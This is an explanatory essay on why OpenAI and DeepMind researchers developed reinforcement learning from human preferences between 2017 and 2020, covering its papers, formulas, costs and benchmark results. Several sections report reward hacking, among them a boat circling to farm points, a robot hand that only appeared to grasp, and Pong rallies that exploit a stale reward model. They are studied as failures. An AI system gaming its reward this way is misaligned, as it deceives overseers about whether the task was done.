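# What the creators of reinforcement learning from human preferences said it was for, 2017 to 2020

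## The documents, their authors and the method in outline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system by having people compare samples of its output. Their choices replace the goal that a programmer would otherwise write down. Researchers at two AI companies, OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London, developed the modern form of RLHF between 2017 and 2020, first on video games and simulated robots and then on text. The technique later became a standard stage in training chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but its creators had written down their reasons for developing it well before then.

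### How the method works

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table. The trained system, which researchers call the policy, receives readings from the robot's sensors and chooses the arm's next movement. The reward function is the rule that calculates the reward from what happened. Before 2017 a programmer usually wrote this rule, which is difficult for table cleaning because the rule has to work from the sensor readings. A programmer might award a point for every object that leaves the tabletop. That count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a clean table, and a robot can earn every point by sweeping the plates onto the floor. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well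 without doing what its designers intended.

Someone who watches two short videos of the robot can usually tell which one shows better cleaning, even if they couldn't write the reward function or steer the arm. RLHF relies on that ability. A second neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many internal numbers to fit examples) trains on many such choices to predict which behavior people prefer. This network is called the reward model, or the "reward predictor" in the 2017 documents. It assigns a number to each piece of behavior, and the policy trains on that number as if it came from a rule a programmer wrote.

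In the 2017 version three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, more or less at random to begin with, and adjusts itself to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. Every so often the software picks two clips of the policy's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person chooses one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far, using a standard formula that links a difference in reward to the chance that a person prefers one clip. The updated model then supplies the reward for the first process.

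As the policy improves it does things that nobody has yet judged, and fresh comparisons cover those too.

The loop carries over to text with few changes. The policy is a language model, a network that writes by predicting the next piece of text. A labeler (a person paid to compare outputs) reads two summaries of the same post instead of watching two clips. By 2020 OpenAI's researchers had also switched from running all the steps at once to running them in sequence. They gathered comparisons in large batches, trained a reward model on them, trained the policy against that model, and could then start another round.

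Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described the design as separating the "What?" from the "How?". The reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. One advantage they saw is that researchers can look for faults in each part separately. If the table robot keeps breaking plates, either the reward model gives high numbers to broken plates, or it is fine and the policy has not learned to earn the reward. The split also means that someone who prefers the clip with the cleaner table need not work out which of the arm's hundreds of small movements made the difference, because the RL algorithm does that.

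### The papers, the blog posts and the people

Three papers form the core of the record, and each came with at least one blog post for a wider audience. Christiano and colleagues released theirs in June 2017. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on it at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) announced it for DeepMind on 12 June in *Learning through human feedback*, and Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray (2017) announced it for OpenAI the next day in *Learning from human preferences*.

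In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues moved the method to language. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. The same eight people signed the accompanying OpenAI post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). In September 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues published *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for which they trained larger models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. The accompanying OpenAI post was *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

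Four papers from 2018 connect the first of these to the other two. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues continued the joint project most directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They called the 2017 paper their "direct predecessor" and added human demonstrations to the comparisons, testing on nine video games. In the other three papers, researchers looked ahead to tasks where a person cannot judge the output unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts and copies of the AI answer the parts. Leike, Krueger and their co-authors proposed recursive reward modeling, in which systems already trained by the method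 help people evaluate the next one.

A handful of names run through all this. The table shows the researchers who signed at least three of the seven papers.

| Paper | Date | Amodei | Christiano | Irving | Legg | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | June 2017 | yes | yes | | yes | yes |
| Irving and colleagues | May 2018 | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei | October 2018 | yes | yes | | | |
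| Ibarz and colleagues | November 2018 | yes | | yes | yes | yes |
| Leike and colleagues | November 2018 | | | | yes | yes |
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Stiennon and colleagues | September 2020 | yes | yes | | | |

Amodei and Christiano are the only two people on all three core papers. Four others (Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu and Alec Radford) worked on both language papers. Geoffrey Irving was not an author in 2020, but that paper's acknowledgments credit him with guidance on earlier iterations of the project. No DeepMind authors appear after 2018, and both language papers are OpenAI's alone, so DeepMind's stated reasons come from the 2017 post, the joint papers and the reward modeling paper.

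The teams matter as well, because they show where in each company the work sat. OpenAI described the 2017 project as representative of what its safety team did, and as a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team. Leike, Martic and Legg likewise presented it as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety. Ziegler and colleagues gave no team, only the company's name. The 2020 paper was a joint project of a group called the Reflection team, with Christiano as its lead. (The order of names is no guide to who led it, since the first four authors drew their places at random.)

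### What was new in 2017

The idea of learning from human judgments predates these documents, and Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work. They wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors, from 2012 and 2014. Akrour's group had also learned a reward from preferences, but on problems small enough that the reward could be a weighted sum of features chosen by hand. Their continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). The robots in the 2017 paper had dozens, and its reward model for video games worked from the screen with no hand-chosen features. Akrour's group asked people to compare whole runs of behavior, while the 2017 team used clips of a second or two. The 2017 team estimated that it collected about a hundred times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time.

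The idea of asking for comparisons between pairs of short segments came from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and co-authors. Wilson's group assumed that the reward measured distance from some unknown ideal policy, and they tested the method only on simulated answers. TAMER, by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, learned a reward function from real human feedback. Its users rated the system's behavior as they watched it live, and Christiano and colleagues pointed out that it had worked on problems where a good policy takes orders of magnitude less time to learn. In some other projects of the period, the system learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which rules out games that take thousands of hours of play to master.

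The 2017 team said their key contribution was "to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning", that is, to RL with large neural networks. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of the field, describes the 2017 paper and its 2018 successor similarly, as extending existing preference-based methods to deep RL. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei applied the phrase "RL from human feedback" to Knox and Stone's work from 2009 as well as to the 2017 paper. In the work on language, Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that Florian Böhm and co-authors had, at the same time, trained a summarizer on a reward learned from human evaluations.

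These researchers can be called "creators" in the limited sense that they made an existing idea work with modern neural networks, using a manageable amount of human time, and then applied it to large language models.

### How to tell what a technique was for

The record offers four kinds of evidence about goals, and they don't deserve equal trust.

The best evidence is an explicit statement of purpose published at the time under the researchers' names or their employer's, before anyone knew what RLHF would become. Amodei, Christiano and Ray began OpenAI's 2017 post by saying that removing the need for people to write goal functions was "one step towards building safe AI systems". OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, which announced the release of code for the method that summer, again described the technique as a step towards safe AI and added that it also suits problems whose rewards are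 hard to specify.

Even so, the documents differ in emphasis depending on their audience. The abstract of the 2017 paper, which went to a machine learning conference, begins with the need to communicate complex goals to RL systems if they are to be useful in the real world. It does not contain the word "safety", and concerns about misaligned objectives first appear in the second paragraph of the introduction. OpenAI's post leads with safety and ends by inviting readers to join the safety team. Someone who read only one of the two could easily get the priorities wrong. Leaving out a qualifier can also overstate the role of safety. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI motivated their methods "in part".

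The choice of experiment is weaker evidence of the method's purpose, because researchers often pick tasks that are easy to measure. Computers could already learn to play Pong without human feedback. Atari games were convenient because they have a score, which the team could hide from the policy during training and check afterwards. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the "ultimate purpose" of human interaction was to solve tasks that have no reward function.

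The experiments are useful mainly as a check on what the authors stated. One aim in the 2017 paper was to let non-experts teach the system. On most of the robot tasks with a known score, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave the feedback after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. For the new behaviors, including a simulated robot's backflip, the authors gave the feedback themselves. Leike, Martic and Legg nevertheless used the backflip in DeepMind's post as an example of what a non-expert's feedback could achieve. The aim was probably sincere, but the evidence that non-experts could meet it came from tasks that already had a reward function, where the method was least needed.

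Plans for future work are easy to write and commit nobody to anything, so they deserve more weight when the same people later carry them out. Ziegler and colleagues ended their 2019 paper intending to collect comparisons in batches, and the 2020 team did so. Plans also deserve more weight when they are repeated. Both language papers looked ahead to training AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge, so this is unlikely to have been a passing remark. A list of fields where a method "could be applied", such as the one in the 2020 paper that runs from dialogue to music generation, shows how general the authors thought the method was, but it is little evidence of why they built it.

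Later recollections rank last among the sources. They can explain things that a conference paper has no room for, such as which alternatives seemed worse or what colleagues were arguing about. But anyone writing after RLHF became central to a large industry knows how it turned out, and may have reasons to defend or regret their part in it. Recollections are useful for filling gaps in the older documents. If the two conflict, the older documents are the better guide to what the authors said at the time, though not necessarily to what they privately thought.

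## Learning a goal from comparisons instead of writing it in code

The first aim in the 2017 documents is to let people give an AI system a goal without writing it as a formula. Christiano and colleagues noted that deep RL had recently advanced furthest on problems where someone could state the goal exactly, such as winning a board game, but that many other tasks have goals that are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". Their examples included cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

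### Why hand-written goals go wrong

To train a robot to scramble eggs, a programmer would have to express "cooked through, broken up, not burned, no shell" as arithmetic on camera pixels and joint forces. It isn't clear how to do that, so the programmer will probably reward something simpler that tends to accompany good scrambled eggs, such as the amount of yellow in the pan. RL then looks for whatever behavior maximizes the yellow, which could mean leaving the yolks raw. Christiano and colleagues argued that simple reward functions often lead to behavior that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

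Amodei gave a fuller version of the argument about three weeks after the paper came out, in an interview titled *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He pointed out that chess and Go require complicated play, but a short script can check who won. Most real tasks can't be checked so simply. A personal assistant has to schedule meetings and make its user's life easier without, for instance, passing private information to the user's boss. Programming all of that would take a very long time and probably introduce an error, while a short program couldn't hold enough information to describe the goal, so the hard-coded reward would be wrong either way.

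Amodei, Christiano and four other researchers had already written about the consequences in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper described two ways a designer can end up with the wrong objective. One is to reward the task and ignore everything around it. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, and a penalty for broken vases does nothing to protect the electrical sockets or the walls. The other is to leave a loophole, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes disables its own vision. These failures would remain even with perfect learning and unlimited data, because the robot is doing exactly what the formula rewards.

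Better algorithms can make a badly specified reward a bigger problem. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post that Leike and Legg co-wrote, describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to flip the block upside down instead of stacking it. A poor algorithm might never find a trick like that, so Krakovna and her colleagues expected correct specification to matter more as algorithms improved.

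The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where Jack Clark and Amodei described a system they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where the boat could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei listed human feedback as a possible remedy and thought that a very small amount might have been enough to stop the circling. They published this six months before the 2017 paper, so they had stated the aim before the team had a result to justify.

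### Why demonstrations were not enough

Programmers who cannot write a reward function can instead show the system what to do. In imitation learning, the system copies the demonstrated behavior directly. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains on it. Clark and Amodei thought demonstrations would have fixed the boat race, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course.

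Christiano and colleagues objected that learning from demonstrations only works for things people can do. They gave the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. A person can recognize a good backflip by a simulated one-legged robot but would struggle to produce one by choosing the force on each joint from moment to moment. The paper's first listed requirement was therefore a method for tasks where people can "only *recognize* the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it".

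In their 2018 reward modeling paper, Leike and colleagues added another reason, which was to leave room for solutions like Move 37, a move DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 that no human would have recommended. Someone who demonstrates a task has to know roughly the best way to do it, and a system that follows the demonstrations typically won't end up much better than the demonstrator. Someone who only judges outcomes can reward a move like that without having thought of it.

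This approach depends on evaluation being easier than performance. Leike and colleagues stated that assumption explicitly, but only for "many tasks". As a counterexample, they said that checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to check than to produce.

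OpenAI wrote in its 2017 post that learning from comparisons could complement imitation learning, which learns from demonstrations, and the 2018 Atari project combined the two.

### From choices to a reward

A person could also score each clip. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially on the robot tasks and the new behaviors. They also tested whether comparisons lost useful information by replacing the person with a program that knew the true reward. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better than one that learned from each clip's exact total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

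The remaining problem is to turn a pile of choices into numbers. The team used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a positive strength, $w$, and sets the chance that the first beats the second to the first one's share of their combined strength:

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2}$$

Here the competitors are clips. The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and adding those up gives the clip's total, $R$. Totals can be negative and strengths cannot, so the team took the exponential of the total as the strength, $w = e^{R}$. The chance that a person prefers clip 1 becomes

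$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{R_1}$ gives the second form, which shows that the prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. The paper compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Adding the same amount to every moment's reward would leave all the predictions unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, so the team normalized the rewards to an average of zero before training the policy.

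Suppose the reward model gives one clip a total reward of 2 and another a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks the first clip is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.731.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. The team used the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. For the whole database of comparisons it is

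$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu(1) \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu(2) \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

where $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and one half if they called a tie. If the person in the example picks the first clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If they pick the second, it is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$. Training adjusts the network to bring the sum down, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the model. Each choice pushes the chosen clip's total up and the other's down, and the push is stronger the less the model expected the choice. A tie pulls the two totals together.

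A person's choice between two clips applies to each clip as a whole and doesn't show which moments led to the preference. A clip of a simulated robot lasts 1.5 seconds and covers 15 to 60 time steps. The network has to learn a reward for each time step so that the clips' total rewards fit hundreds of such choices.

As the difference in totals grows, the formula's predicted chance approaches certainty, but people sometimes misclick or lose attention even when the answer is obvious. The team therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. In the example, this lowers the probability to $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.708$ and slightly raises the loss for choosing the first clip, to 0.345. The assumption has a larger effect when the model gives one clip a high probability and the person chooses the other, as the table shows.

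| Difference in totals | Chance of picking the higher clip, plain formula | Same, with 10% random answers | Loss if the person picks the lower clip, plain formula | Same, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.843 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | more than 0.999 | 0.950 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

The adjustment prevents any single answer from adding more than about 3 to the loss. Under the plain formula, one mistake on an obvious pair could outweigh dozens of ordinary answers.

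### Three behaviors that had no reward function

The most direct test of this aim used three behaviors for which the software had no reward. In their post for DeepMind, Leike and colleagues said these behaviors tested whether people could specify a goal not already present in the environment.

- **A backflip.** The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.
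- **Running on one leg.** The Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward while standing on one leg, from 800 comparisons in under an hour.
- **Keeping level with traffic.** Enduro is a driving game in which players score by overtaking. From about 1,300 comparisons, the policy learned to stay almost exactly even with other moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background confused it.

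Enduro is the clearest example, because the team also trained on the game's normal goal and gave labelers written instructions for each version. For the normal goal, the team told them to favor passing cars. For "even mode", it told them to favor neither passing nor falling behind, and that having no cars around was also fine. The simulator, networks and training settings stayed the same, so changing the goal took a couple of sentences in plain English and new choices from the labelers.

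The use of a neural network to learn the reward suggests that the new behaviors were more than an afterthought. The standard robot tasks have simple reward functions, in which no term is more complicated than a product of two measurements. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that a simpler method could have learned these. They used a neural network so that the same system would also work with more complicated rewards, and gave the new behaviors as the example.

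There is less evidence of success than for the standard tasks. Without a reward function there is no score, so the authors described the goal in words and published videos of the result. They didn't report how often training succeeded, and no outside judges rated the videos. The instructions to contractors include guidance for "even mode", so the team may have considered having contractors teach that behavior, but according to the paper, the authors gave the feedback for all three results.

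The backflip also allows a comparison with the alternative, because the OpenAI team wrote a reward function for it by hand. That took two hours. OpenAI published the code, which amounts to this:

$$\text{reward} = \text{spin} \times (1 + 0.3 \times \text{height} + 0.1 \times \text{effort} + 0.05 \times \text{backslide})$$

Spin is how fast the robot's body rotates backwards, and backslide is how fast the robot travels backwards. Effort adds up each joint's force multiplied by its speed. No term measures whether the robot completes a turn or lands upright. The researchers had to guess that rewarding the robot for spinning backwards, with more reward when it was high up and pushing hard, would produce backflips. The robot did learn to backflip, though they judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the version trained from comparisons.

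This is decent evidence that comparisons can be quicker, but it covers only one behavior, and the new method's developers did the timing and judged the elegance themselves. The formula has its own advantages, since anyone can read, copy and rerun it without collecting any judgments.

In the longer version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for behaviors like the backflip. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that their colleagues at OpenAI had written one for the backflip in an afternoon. The conference version's phrase, "hard-to-specify", is more defensible and fits the backflip. But the backflip doesn't show that the method can teach something for which nobody could write a reward. Stronger examples, such as conversation, came only with the later work on language.

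### Usefulness and safety in the three texts

The paper and the blog posts also emphasize different reasons for this aim. The paper first says that overcoming the problem of hard-to-specify goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" and could extend the reach of machine learning in general. It raises misalignment second, and calls communicating our real objectives to RL systems a significant step towards addressing it. The conclusion includes both reasons, describing the result as a step towards practical applications and ending with the hope that powerful systems will serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

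The order is reversed in the posts. Leike and colleagues opened DeepMind's post with the benefits they expected from AI, in areas such as climate change and healthcare, then turned to the need to build it responsibly. They said a central question in technical AI safety is how people can tell a system what they want and, importantly, what they don't want. The DeepMind and OpenAI posts both include a warning, in almost the same words, that getting a goal slightly wrong could lead to undesirable or even dangerous behavior. The wording in the paper is milder, referring to behavior that fails to satisfy the designer or is "bizarre".

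Dario Amodei's remarks in early July 2017, which the blogger jefftk (2017) summarized in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, suggest that usefulness and safety were both real motives. Amodei divided intelligence into predicting the world, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals, and thought that research had concentrated on the first two. In his view, the neglect of goals mainly limited what people could use learning systems for at the time. The same neglect could become dangerous later if prediction and action advanced far enough ahead of work on goals, because researchers might then build very capable systems with little experience of specifying complex goals.

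Amodei made the same connection when he told Wiblin that the method served both to solve tasks whose reward functions were too hard to specify and to make systems safer. He also thought safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, partly because experiments would show whether it worked. Its connection to safety was therefore less clear, and some colleagues at OpenAI saw this kind of work as machine learning with no obvious link to advanced AI. Amodei accepted that they might be right if future systems were different enough, and he was content with that outcome.

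These conversations took place within weeks of the paper, but they give only one author's account. The three DeepMind authors may have weighed the two reasons differently.

### A learned reward is still a proxy

The argument against hand-written rewards is that they are proxies for what people want, and that RL exploits the mismatch between the two. A reward model is also a proxy. It predicts which clip a person would choose, which can differ from what is good for them or even from what they would choose with more information.

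In its post, OpenAI cautions that the method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct", and gives the example of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A less obvious example is in the paper. The standard robot tasks penalize large forces at the joints, but the team removed that penalty from its experiments because people cannot see forces in a video. This was a sensible way to make the comparison fair. For the same reason, though, video comparisons are a poor way to teach a robot to limit wear on its motors, if a designer cares about that.

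A reward model can also be wrong about situations that no one has judged. The team tested what happens when all the feedback comes at the start of training. In Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept rallies going indefinitely. Leike and colleagues explained that the policy keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to predict rewards for situations that no one has compared. If a prediction is too high, the policy learns to reach that situation. They called this reward hacking, a term researchers also use for failures of hand-written rewards.

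Unlike a fixed formula, a learned reward can be corrected with more comparisons. A person who sees the endless rally can prefer a clip in which someone scores, and the next update lowers the reward for rallying. Krakovna and colleagues made this point in 2020 while listing learned rewards among those that systems can game. The correction depends on people noticing the problem. If they can't see the fault, as with the hand that seemed to hold the object, more comparisons of the same kind would reinforce the error.

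Casper, Davies and colleagues later reached a similarly balanced view in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They credited the method with reducing reward hacking relative to hand-written proxies, but said that no form of RLHF can fully prevent the hacking of imperfect learned rewards. They also noted that when the true reward is unknown, researchers test the system with the same human approval that trained it, so errors in the training feedback go unnoticed in testing. The backflip is an example, because the people who judged the finished behavior had also given the feedback.

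Casper and colleagues also criticized comparisons for not showing how much better one option is than the other. Suppose a labeler always scores option A at 1. The labeler correctly scores option B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its value in the rest and scores it 0. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it above B, even though B is worth at least 4 on average.

The creators' documents differ on how far they thought the approach could go. Amodei told Wiblin that "by no means does this solve all safety problems" and called it a little progress on one of them. A year later, Leike and colleagues hoped that reward modeling could solve every problem that comes from giving a system the wrong incentives. They argued that if any behavior avoids all those problems, some reward function would lead a perfect learner to it. This argument does not establish that human feedback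 can find such a function. They stated as an assumption that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and warned readers not to treat the proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

### Whose preferences

Christiano and colleagues refer throughout their paper to "the human", as if there were only one. Their database records two clips and a choice, and the model doesn't use information about who made the choice. If 60 of every 100 labelers prefer one kind of behavior and 40 prefer another, the plain formula fits best when the first has a reward about 0.41 higher. The policy then maximizes the reward, so when it can choose between the two, it will tend to choose the majority's preference every time. The paper mentions inconsistency between contractors only as one possible reason human feedback sometimes did worse than simulated answers.

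In practice, the researchers decided what counted as good. They told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and then defined "better." For the Hopper's standard task, the first priority was moving to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. The contractors judged which clip better matched the researchers' preference. This is harmless for a simulated robot, but it leaves open who should write the instructions when the behavior affects other people.

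Amodei also told Wiblin he worried that a person, organization or state with bad goals could use even a safe system with human-level abilities to pursue them. He treated this as a separate problem from mistakes in specifying goals. A better way of communicating goals would not prevent such misuse, because it would work for those users too.

The 2018 reward modeling paper explicitly sets aside the question of whose preferences a system should learn. Leike and colleagues grouped it with the questions of how to trade off different users' preferences and when a system should disobey, and called the group the "preference payload". They considered only one system serving one user and left these questions out of scope "despite their obvious importance". They thought the method was neutral between ethical and political frameworks, as long as people could supply enough feedback.

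Casper and colleagues dispute part of that, arguing that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society and that treating disagreement as noise lets the majority win, possibly at the expense of under-represented groups. Their criticism applies to any version of the method that pools many people's choices into one reward model, as the 2017 experiments with contractors did. The 2018 proposal avoids this problem only while each system has a single user.

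## Keeping people in the training loop at an affordable cost

People have to supply the preferences that a reward model learns, and their time costs far more than a simulated robot's. Christiano and colleagues therefore made being "economical with user feedback" one of the four requirements for their method. They said in their abstract that they had cut the cost of human oversight enough for practical use with the most advanced RL systems. In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues wrote that involving people throughout training lets them "spot and correct any undesired behaviours", which they called a crucial part of any safety system.

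People "in the loop" compared samples of behavior while the policy was still training. They didn't approve actions in advance, and they had no role once training ended. OpenAI called this "occasional human feedback" when it released its code. The software took its clips from the policy's past behavior, so a labeler who saw a robot fall could make later falls less likely but couldn't prevent that one. A fall does no harm in a simulator, but for settings where it would, Ibarz and colleagues cited a different approach by William Saunders and co-authors, in which human feedback blocks unsafe actions.

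### Five hours of judgments for five weeks of play

Each Atari policy in the 2017 paper trained for 50 million time steps. At 15 steps a second, that is about 926 hours, or more than five weeks, of continuous play. If a person had to score every moment, paying them the US minimum wage just to watch would cost about $6,700. Christiano and colleagues called this direct use of human feedback "prohibitively expensive".

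The reward model takes over nearly all of this scoring. On the Atari games, it learned from 5,500 human comparisons and supplied a reward for all 50 million steps. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost about $36 at minimum wage, while a day on a rented single-GPU machine cost about $25. Halving the labor would save about $18 on a run that cost about $61. The paper concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns.

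Christiano and colleagues left this calculation out of the conference version. Leike and colleagues took the opposite view in DeepMind's post, writing that people still had to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before the method could work on real-world problems. Both views are reasonable because the cost of a comparison depends on the task. An Atari comparison cost less than a cent, and the instructions asked only that the person play the game for five minutes first. Comparing two medical treatment plans would cost far more. The $36 also leaves out the time researchers spent writing instructions and managing contractors.

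The paper puts the share of the policy's behavior that people reviewed at less than 1%, while DeepMind's post gives around 0.1%. In the Atari experiments, according to the paper's appendix, each comparison showed two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of all training steps. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes, or about 1% of the roughly 70 hours of simulated experience OpenAI reported.

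The paper also states that a separate reward model cuts the human interaction needed by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or a factor of a thousand. That fits DeepMind's 0.1%, but the reduction depends on what one counts. A thousand is a fair round number between two measures of the Atari reduction, which was about 180-fold in footage watched and about 9,000-fold in number of judgments, since people made one judgment for every 9,000 steps.

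The team also tried to get more out of each judgment. Labelers needed a while just to understand a very short clip, but for longer clips, the time they took grew in proportion to the length. The team therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which labeling time was still proportional to length. For Atari, it requested 500 comparisons before training began, then gradually reduced the rate of requests to about a tenth of its initial level by the end.

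A third measure worked less well. The team trained three reward models together and showed people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. OpenAI's post presents this as a feature of the method, with people giving feedback where the system is "most uncertain". In the paper, Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and reported that it made the results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues later found it no better than picking clips at random, and dropped it.

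### The 2017 benchmarks

To test whether so little feedback was enough, the researchers used tasks with a known score and hid the score from the policy. On the Atari games, they blacked out the part of the screen that displays it. The standard robot simulations restart when the robot falls over, which gives the policy a hint that falling is bad. The researchers removed these restarts so that feedback was the only guide to the task.

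They then compared three sources of reward: a reward model trained on human choices, a reward model trained on simulated choices from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score, and the true score itself, as in ordinary RL. They wanted to do nearly as well as ordinary RL with much less information, and did not expect to beat it.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human labels nearly matched ordinary RL, although it was less stable. Depending on the task, a human label was worth between half a simulated label and a whole one. On the Ant task, however, human labels did significantly better than simulated ones. Labelers had been told to prefer clips in which the four-legged robot stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to walk. With 1,400 simulated labels, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning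 from Human Preferences* suggested that the reward model had learned to give credit for anything that usually comes before a reward, which gives the policy earlier guidance.

The seven Atari games were harder. With simulated answers, the method matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually came near it on Seaquest and Qbert. It improved substantially on Space Invaders and Breakout but did not match ordinary RL. With 5,500 human labels, it mostly performed similarly to or slightly worse than it did with the same number of simulated answers, and often about as well as with 3,300. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives labeling errors, disagreements between contractors and the uneven pace of their work as possible reasons for the shortfall. Across both sets of tasks, each experiment with human labels took between 30 minutes and five hours of human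 time.

Enduro was the clearest success for human labels. A beginner that steers at random rarely overtakes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, and both ordinary RL and training on simulated answers did poorly. Labelers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, even before the policy had passed a car. The policy trained on their choices beat the team's ordinary RL algorithm. Leike and colleagues called the result superhuman. Christiano and colleagues said it was comparable to what a different RL algorithm, DQN, achieves from the score, so the gain partly reflected how poorly the team's own algorithm did on this game.

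On Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks, the policy trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that short clips of the game might be confusing to judge. Training with simulated answers eventually worked, which supports that explanation, because those answers came from the game's score rather than from someone watching clips.

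DeepMind's post describes the failures more harshly than the paper does. Leike and colleagues wrote that in a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout", the system "failed to work at all". The paper reports substantial improvement on Breakout, to a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels. But that passage is about simulated answers, and the post may have meant the human-labeled run. Each human result came from a single run, while the others were averages of three or five, so the human result for any one game is weak evidence.

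### When the feedback stopped

The endless Pong rallies appeared when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The simulated answers always matched the true score, so careless labelers did not cause the failure.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" explained that comparisons of early behavior capture only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and seldom wins a point, so its clips probably contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad and very little about winning one. A reward model trained on those clips would give a nearly perfect score to a player that never misses. The paper concluded that, in general, human feedback must be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

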